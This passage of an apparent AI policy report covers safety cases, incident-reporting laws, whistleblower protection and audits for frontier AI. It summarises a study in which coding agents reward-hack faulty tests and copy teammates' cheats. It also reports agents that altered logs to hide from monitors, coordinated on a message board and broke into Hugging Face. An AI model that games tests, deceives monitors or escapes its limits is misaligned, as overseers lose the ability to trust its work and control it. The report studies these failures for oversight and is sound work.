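McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, call tests of a model's general abilities "upstream" safety. Traditional engineering is "downstream", because it judges a product where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot needs a gentle grip in a care home, where frail people may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important protection may be a switch that lets maintenance staff disable the robot before they approach. A test of the robot's strength would be relevant in both places but wouldn't establish that it was safe in either.

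A model evaluation has the same limit, since it usually leaves out the customer's tools, the permissions that staff grant, and the people and other agents that give the model instructions. It may also miss mistakes the model makes before reaching a correct answer. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check whether the booking is correct, so an agent can pass them despite making a serious mistake at an earlier step.

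Engineers sometimes analyse a part before they know where it will go. The car industry has a standard for this, but McDermid and colleagues found such analysis difficult even for an electric motor. The motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing an actual car. A frontier model has far more possible uses than a motor.

### How cheating spread among agents

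The best evidence that a model behaves differently around others comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests for its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault, but an agent could also cheat by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned its wrong answer.

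Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. In the first team experiment, the agents came up with the cheats themselves. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap could be because some problems were easier to cheat on, so in later experiments Vaid planted the same cheat in the record and changed one feature at a time.

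The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's family, which supplied about 80 per cent of the agents. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task alone, with a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted | 44% |
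| One teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with a warning from an honest agent in the team chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. They often cited it in their written reasoning, and they copied a cheat far more often when the record labelled it as accepted. But agents can also learn a working method from a rejected cheat, which would explain why rejection gave such limited protection. The AI reviewer was nearly perfect by the usual measure, approving only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

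Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of other agents. When honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30.

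The habit of cheating did not always carry over to a new problem. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

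The results also varied by model. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid concludes that evaluations of isolated agents miss this kind of misbehaviour, but they could catch some of it. In the second row of the table, one sentence about acceptance raised cheating from 7 to 44 per cent without any teammates, and an ordinary test of one agent could include that wording. Only a test with teammates would reveal the further rise from 44 to 96 per cent.

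None of this measures how often agents cheat in products that people use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem that no honest program could pass. Real work is sometimes impossible too, as some of OpenAI's July tasks may have been, but nobody knows how often. The agents also worked without the monitoring and staff that a careful company would add, and cheating on a coding exercise is very different from breaking into another company. But the study shows that a good result for a single agent may not hold in a team, so single-agent tests are an incomplete basis for releasing a model meant to work in a team.

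A developer could easily add a shared record to its own evaluations, since many of Vaid's conditions needed only 84 agents. Testing every arrangement would be much harder. If a deployment has ten features that may be present or absent, such as web access or a second agent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At 84 agents each, that comes to 86,016 runs for one type of task, and customers will still think of features beyond those ten.

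### What a safety case contains

Nobody can test every arrangement, so whoever plans to run a system has to argue from limited tests that it will be safe. Engineers call the written argument a safety case. It is structured, backed by evidence, and argues that the system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulators introduced safety cases in 1965, and the practice later spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks.

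*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the claim to be proved, and it must concern an outcome. "We carried out the best available tests" does not qualify, because it describes a procedure. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the claim holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise.

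A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. In the safety case, the developer also has to justify the framework. If a model is below a threshold the developer set, the developer must explain why models below that threshold are safe enough. For today's models, the developer may argue that they are incapable of causing a catastrophe. For more dangerous models, it would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm.

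In an example safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least 10⁻⁷ of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to software, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds these margins, the argument no longer holds and the developer must write a new one.

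No test could confirm that probability directly. If a system runs for n years without an accident, statistics alone can support, with 95 per cent confidence, a yearly probability below about:

3 ÷ n

Showing from operating experience alone that the yearly probability of an accident is below 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million years without an accident. Nearly all the confidence must therefore come from the safety case's argument, so its assumptions need close scrutiny.

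### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its payroll software. Its claim is that, for the next six months, the agent will not cause serious harm through a change that staff fail to stop or reverse in time. The argument might have four parts:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | The argument lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can propose changes but cannot install them | The account's permissions, and two weeks of attempts by hired testers to get around them | Anyone gives the agent a new tool or an exception |
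| Reviewers catch 95% of harmful changes | A trial in which the company hid 200 harmful changes in ordinary work and reviewers caught 190 | Each reviewer has to check more changes per day than in the trial |
| Staff can act on an alert before installation | Drills in which they paused the agent within 12 minutes, while every change waits an hour | The wait becomes shorter, or nobody on the night shift may order a pause |
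| The agent works alone | Network records that show no contact with other agents | Another agent gains access to the same files |

The argument should also lapse when the company changes the model, even if the new one scores higher on every benchmark. The reviewers' 95 per cent figure came from tests on harmful changes that resembled the old agent's code. The reviewers might miss more of the new agent's mistakes because its explanations are better.

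The second and third rows have to be independent, which is easy to overlook. Suppose that the monitoring program misses 10 per cent of harmful changes. If its misses have nothing to do with the reviewers', both will miss:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

That is 5 harmful changes in 1,000. But if the same persuasive comments in the code mislead both the reviewers and the monitor, the two together could miss as many as 50 in 1,000. The company can check this by running the monitor on the 10 changes that the reviewers missed. If it catches nine, the lower figure is plausible, although the company would want a larger trial before relying on it. If it catches two, the two together have missed 8 changes out of 200, or 4 per cent, and the monitor adds very little. Readers could not detect this common-cause failure from a report that gave only the two separate success rates.

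Staff can act on the conditions in the right-hand column. For example, OpenAI intended to keep its agents apart during the July test. If a safety case had included that condition, finding the message board on 27 June would have invalidated the case for continuing, whatever staff thought of the messages. This works only if the people on call know the conditions and have the authority to stop.

### Objections to safety cases

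People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Leveson and other critics think safety cases can give false assurance. Engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that merely approves what the company had already decided to do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report a similar complaint from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases are bad for developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

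Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case starts at the design stage and gathers evidence about hazards until the system is retired. They think AI researchers have borrowed the term without most of the practice. In much of the work on frontier models, the developer writes its safety case after training and essentially argues that the tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for weak systems. They think such arguments matter more as models become more capable and harder to understand.

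This answers the charge that safety cases ignore evidence well, but it answers the charge of bias less well, because a team can deceive itself for years. Some AI researchers suggest pairing each safety case with a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. That history is a reason for caution, but a company can still pay a second team to challenge the first team's argument without adopting a new type of document. STPA would help that team because it starts from losses and hazards instead of from the claim that the system is safe.

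Buhl and colleagues list the shortage of capacity to review safety cases as a main obstacle, for companies as well as regulators. They recommend that developers start writing and sharing safety cases now, so that both they and regulators can practise, and that governments support independent reviewers. These steps are sensible but slow. On its present budget, CAISI could not examine a full safety case for every major model and review it again whenever a change made it lapse. Outside auditors could take on some of the work. Regulators could also require safety cases only for the most dangerous uses, including internal ones.

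The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is limited. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and add that such evidence is hard to produce for rare events. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, which is some evidence, but practitioners have a stake in the answer. A deeper problem is that nobody yet knows how to show reliably that a much more capable model would be safe.

Defenders can reply that a failed safety case is informative. If a developer can't explain why its agent is safe enough, the starting assumption applies and the agent should stay switched off. But someone has to enforce that assumption, and no government in the first table above can do so before a release. In the United States, a developer whose safety case fails may still sell the model.

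## Incident reports and whistleblowers

Frontier AI laws sometimes require a developer to tell the authorities when a model fails, either inside the company or after its release. In Leveson's terms, such a report is feedback to a higher level of the control structure. It is useful if it arrives while someone can still limit the harm, or if it leads to a better rule before the same failure happens elsewhere.

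### From an alert to a changed rule

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an agent at a Californian developer copies a password and then alters its own activity log to hide this from the monitor. An engineer notices on 4 March. On 9 March the company's lawyers decide that this was a critical safety incident, which developers have to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The report is due on 19 March if the incident was discovered when the engineer noticed it, or on 24 March if it was discovered when the lawyers made their decision.

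The company files the report with California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential reporting portal, which members of the public can also use. The law requires the form to cover the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company does not have to explain the cause or what it has changed since.

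The office must review the report and may share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The act does not empower the office to inspect the company or order a change, and does not provide for warning other developers. The incident would next appear in the office's yearly report of January 2028, anonymized and combined with others. If legislators amended the law that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2029, 22 months after the agent altered its log. A state department also recommends yearly updates to the act's definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to its definition of an incident.

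*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state's early choices, such as how to sort incoming reports, will shape its approach for years. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

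*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the act supports this objection, because the office can read what companies send but has no way to find out what they left out.

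New York can respond faster. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will recommend changes to the law every year from 2028. The office can also write regulations, including rules on what developers must disclose after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency help amend a developer's procedures after a report. That could fix one company's problem in weeks, but the agency would need staff who understood the company's systems well.

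| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Review and share it |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours from deciding that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Review and share it, write regulations, propose changes to the law |
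| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Review and share it, propose changes to the law |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days from becoming aware, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office | Follow up under the AI Act, with fines for breaches |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours | Commerce Department | Suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

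In all three states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York also requires the ordinary report within 72 hours, as Wiley notes, and the Illinois act likewise requires both the alert and the report. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

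Sources disagree on two of these entries. The 72 hours for the federal bill come from *Congress moves at tech pace*, while the National Law Review gives 24. The National Law Review also says Illinois's incident reports start in 2028, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets that date for frameworks and audits and gives no delayed start for incident reports. The federal bill would take precedence over new state laws on incident reporting, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

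### Events that the definitions leave out

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It can be any of four things:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

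A thief could therefore copy an entire frontier model without triggering a state report, as long as nobody was hurt. The U.S. House bill would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is killed or injured. This is much closer to system safety, which treats loss of control as a hazard and an injury as a loss. If a developer reports only after someone is injured, the authorities can no longer prevent the accident.

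Other federal proposals also cover earlier signs. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight. The department would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious threats. Crowell & Moring describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would also cover failures of critical safeguards.

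The European Code covers more types of incident than the state laws and calls for more detailed reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports cover the chain of events, the company's response and a root cause analysis. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a disruption of critical infrastructure is enough to require a report. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* finds that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting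 open, which gives companies some leeway.

None of the laws in force deals well with near misses, events that could have caused a loss but did not. The European form covers near misses only when they are part of a pattern connected to a serious incident that the company is already reporting. If an agent escapes its sandbox ten times without doing damage, the AI Office may not learn of those escapes until a later one causes a serious incident.

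The slow weakening of safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues call drift is even harder to report. The American forms require an incident date, which drift doesn't have. A company that adds two exceptions to its access rules every week has more than a hundred after a year, without any single event to report.

Reporting deadlines also don't help with incidents that nobody has recognised. Anthropic did not identify its January break-in for about seven months, and a deadline that runs from discovery could not have started in that time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code partly addresses this problem. Signatories agree to keep track of relevant information in advance, on the grounds that it is often scattered and that companies may lose or overwrite it before they know an incident has happened. This doesn't ensure that anyone checks the records, but Anthropic found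 its fourth incident only because it still had its records.

### The deadlines applied to the July incident

California's law was the only American one in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in probably did not meet its definition of a reportable incident. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion, which leaves deception as the only possible ground for reporting. The agents did try to hide their cheating, in a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI could argue that this did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report, because the act exempts these reports from public-records requests.

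If every rule had been in force and had covered the events, the time allowed for reporting might have started on 27 June, when on-call staff traced an alert to the agents and their message board, or on 20 July, when staff connected the agents to Hugging Face.

| Deadline | Report due if the clock started on 27 June | Report due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois, FRONTIER Act) | 30 June | 23 July |
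| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 2 July | 25 July |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 4 July | 27 July |
| 15 days (California) | 12 July | 4 August |

The agents were in Hugging Face's live systems from 11 to 13 July. If the reporting period starts in June, every deadline except California's falls before the break-in, and California's falls a day after the break-in began. If it starts in July, even the earliest deadline falls ten days after the agents had finished. The possible starting dates are 23 days apart, while the longest and shortest deadlines differ by only 12 days, so the starting date affects when a report is due more than the length of the deadline does.

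The New York and Illinois acts are better worded, because their reporting deadlines can start to run when a developer learns the relevant facts, even if it has not yet concluded that an incident occurred. A company therefore gains less by delaying its analysis. But the acts do not settle whose knowledge counts as the developer's. On 27 June the staff who had the facts did not think the test had to stop, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board.

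An early report might not have stopped the break-in either. On 30 June, a state office would have received a short statement that agents in a hacking test had taken over shared software and were exchanging messages. Someone there would have had to recognize the danger, which OpenAI's own staff had missed, and then persuade OpenAI to stop.

### How much changes while a report waits

Delay also makes the lessons of an incident out of date. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and counts the longest ones that a model completes half the time. After t months, the length has grown by a factor of:

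2^(t ÷ 3.6)

| Delay | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | New York's and Illinois's deadline | 1.02 times |
| 15 days | California's deadline | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | A quarterly summary | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | A little less than Anthropic's delay in recognising its January incident | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | A yearly state report | 10 times |
| 22 months | The altered log and the amended law in the example above | About 70 times |

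These figures measure capability, not risk. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the trend may not stay steady for 22 months. The table still shows that the difference between 72 hours and 15 days hardly affects how current the lessons from an incident are, though it can be decisive during an attack. Most of the delay in learning from an incident comes after the report arrives. Illinois will not publish its first yearly report until January 2029, so an incident in its first month of reporting could wait two years, during which the same formula gives a hundredfold growth in task length.

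California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, to warn the state before anything goes wrong. This duty is weaker than the quarterly schedule suggests, because the act does not specify how often a developer must make an assessment. A developer can also choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and they tell the office in writing. New York and Illinois require their offices to agree to any other schedule.

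A fixed schedule is also a poor trigger for these summaries. If a company replaces its coding agent the day after it sends one, the state could rely on a description of the old agent for three months. It would be better to require a new summary whenever the company starts using a much more capable model or gives its agents important new permissions, with the quarterly summary as a minimum. Companies would object to the extra paperwork, but a careful developer should be reassessing its safeguards at those times anyway.

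### Near misses and accident investigation in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn other airlines.

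The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on safety warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and alerts the industry to hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

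The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the aviation regulator, investigates accidents. It cannot make rules, but the Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days. Courts may not use the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. The board also chooses what to investigate, whereas OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only one week of a problem that had begun in May.

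The AI industry has only the beginnings of such a system. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the paper, it is unclear exactly how companies use the agreement. A pending House bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would support voluntary reports of flaws. Either the agreement or the bill could help when competitors share a weak point, such as the testing firm that both Anthropic and Meta used.

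An AI reporting system modelled on aviation's would also need a shared definition of a near miss. Air traffic controllers have minimum distances between aircraft, so they can recognise a near miss even when both crews thought the flight was normal. AI developers have no common equivalent. They could take safety constraints from a hazard analysis and count any violation as a near miss, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test or contacting an agent it should not be able to reach. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a near miss to report in late May.

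Confidentiality would also be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual incident could identify the company and perhaps the team. Publishing a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help attackers. An AI scheme would probably have to send technical warnings to other developers in confidence and give the public less detail.

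AI accident investigators would also need different evidence. A plane crash leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, while a company can delete a model or overwrite its logs within hours. The law would have to make developers preserve the exact model, its instructions, its permissions and the surrounding software. Investigators could then rerun the event hundreds of times with one condition changed, which crash investigators can't do. OpenAI's own experiments after July worked this way. Major air accident investigations often take a year or longer, but an AI board would need to issue warnings within days and leave the full explanation for later.

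### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblowers provide feedback when the normal route fails, for example because a manager misunderstands a warning or prefers not to pass it on. California forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who discloses a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists. In court, the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that employees can bring these cases themselves.

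Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An internal channel like this would have suited the failure at OpenAI better than a tip to the government, because the warning signs never reached the right managers. But a quarterly summary for directors would have been far too slow, because the break-in came two weeks later.

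The protection is also narrow. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not include a network engineer. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. But neither law clearly protects someone who has only seen an agent do something odd and can't yet explain why it matters. OpenAI's staff were in roughly that position in May and June. Safety engineers most want to hear about these early, uncertain signs.

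California's list of protected recipients includes the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but not the Office of Emergency Services, so an employee who used the state's incident portal would have to rely on the general law. Illinois avoids this by adding its emergency agency to the list, and it separately protects any employee who discloses a violation of the act in good faith. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. In Europe, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter consider the current protections limited and recommend that the AI Office set up its own channel for anonymous disclosures.

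Neither California nor Illinois lists journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who feared their companies' models were too unsafe to release could not rely on these whistleblower protections if they told Axios. Yet Americans for Responsible Innovation expects press reports to be one of the main ways California learns of violations.

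## Independent audits and layers of oversight

An incident report depends on a company noticing an incident and deciding that it counts. Outside auditors can look for problems that the company missed or chose not to report. They examine records and systems, question staff, and compare what they find with a standard. Much of what they can find depends on the standard.

### Following a plan and having a good one

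A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own plan. For example, a developer might promise in its safety framework that staff will read one in every 20 alerts about its AI agents. If the monitoring program raises 4,000 alerts over three months and an auditor confirms from the logs that staff read 200 of them, the company passes.

An adequacy audit asks whether the plan works. If ten of those alerts concerned real break-ins, and staff chose what to read at random, the chance that they missed all ten is about:

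0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The company kept its promise but probably overlooked every break-in. A compliance audit would have missed this system-level failure because everyone did what the plan required, though it would have caught a component fault, such as a night shift that skipped its reviews.

Compliance audits are still worth having, because companies lose track of their safeguards. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, for eleven months. A yearly audit on a random date would have had an 11-in-12 chance of falling within that period. To find the gap, though, the auditor would have had to test the classifier, not just read the document describing it.

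Under the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer must give its compliance auditor timely access to its records, staff and systems, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. In the report, the auditor explains any material departures from the framework, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of the framework have real authority. This assessment of controls goes beyond checking formal compliance and could expose duties with no named owner, like the four that Carlucci and colleagues found.

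### What experts wanted in 2024

Outside audits had plenty of support before any of these laws existed. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether each of 27 safeguards would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Each range below shows the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

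| Safeguard | Experts who agreed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and shared security information | 70–91% | Reports compulsory in California and the EU, and from January in New York and Illinois |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required in the EU for models with systemic risk. California requires large developers to publish how they do it |
| Outside audit of a model before release | 62–87% | No American or EU law makes a developer pass one |
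| Outside assessment of the company's testing methods | 63–83% | Mostly voluntary |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Law in California, and from January in Illinois |
| Board risk committees and internal audit teams | 59–79% | Promised in a voluntary accord |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Not adopted. Developers set their own thresholds |

Legislators have mostly adopted measures that give them information. They have been slower to adopt measures that would take decisions away from the developer, such as whether a model is ready for release.

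The survey measured opinions, not results, and fewer than 8 per cent of respondents worked in industry. It also assumed that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. The support it found for audits is therefore weak evidence that voluntary audits would work, or compulsory ones that regulators lack the staff to check.

### Yearly audits and licensed verifiers

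Illinois's yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, and the National Law Review notes that a large developer can be fined for failing to obtain one.

The first draft of the federal proposal, from June, would have required licensed auditors to check every large developer's compliance with its safety plan every six months, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. The bill introduced in July would instead require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit by a firm that does not need a licence. Very large developers would also need a licensed private verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

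| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the company do what it promised? | Does the company do what it promised? | Are its safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who can do it | Independent firm with expertise in frontier models | Independent firm with expertise in frontier models | Independent body licensed by the Commerce Department |
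| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |

The July bill is better than the draft for the largest companies, because a verifier, unlike a compliance auditor, could fail the company in the example above. The verifier must also look at internal use of models. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to report this to the company and the government. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce secretary. For other large developers, the bill is weaker than the draft because audits are half as frequent and auditors need no licence.

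The standard that verifiers would apply is worrying. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly probability of a catastrophe stays below:

$100 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.01

A risk of 1 per cent a year amounts to nearly 10 per cent over a decade. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks, but a patient who takes a drug usually receives both. Many of the people a frontier model puts at risk might never use it. A verifier with expertise in computer security would also have no special ability to estimate a model's benefits.

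The bill would fine a developer that refused access or did not respond to the verifier's recommendations, but it does not list failing to carry them out as a punishable violation. A company could therefore avoid a fine by replying on time that it planned to do nothing. The Commerce Department could close this gap, because the bill lets it decide by regulation when corrective action is required.

The verifiers would also take a long time to start work. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the department would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first verifier in March 2028, companies would have until March 2029 to hire one. By then, the models could be far more capable than today's.

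### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
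2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The second layer could have helped OpenAI in July, because a team checking what its reasoning monitor covered should easily have found that the monitor was off during the tests. The fourth layer makes a named group responsible for following up.

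But the accord imposes no penalties and no duty to publish. The feedback goes only to the company's own board, so the government, a hospital that relies on the model or a competitor with the same weakness may never learn what the auditor found. Business Standard reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

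The accord's main advantage is that companies can act on it now, more than a year before the first Illinois audits. It says that writing these measures into law may eventually make sense. Until then, a company that drops a layer of oversight risks only embarrassment if someone finds out.

### When four layers fail together

Suppose that each of the four layers misses one problem in ten. If their mistakes have nothing to do with one another, the share of problems that gets past all four is:

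0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is 1 problem in 10,000. Now suppose that in 2 per cent of cases, a common cause disables all four layers at once. In the other 98 per cent they work independently, as before. The share they miss becomes:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0201

That is 201 problems in 10,000, about 200 times as many. The same method shows which improvements would help:

| Arrangement | Problems missed in 10,000 |
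|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 1 |
| A common cause disables all four in 2% of cases | 201 |
| The same, with a fifth layer that the common cause also disables | 200 |
| The same four layers, but each normally misses only one problem in 100 | 200 |
| The same four layers, but the common cause arises in only 1% of cases | 101 |
| The same four layers, but the common cause cannot affect one of them | 21 |

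Adding a layer or making each layer ten times better barely reduces the number of misses, while protecting a single layer from the common cause removes about nine-tenths of them. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for any AI company. But as long as common causes account for most of the misses, a company should make one check independent before it adds another.

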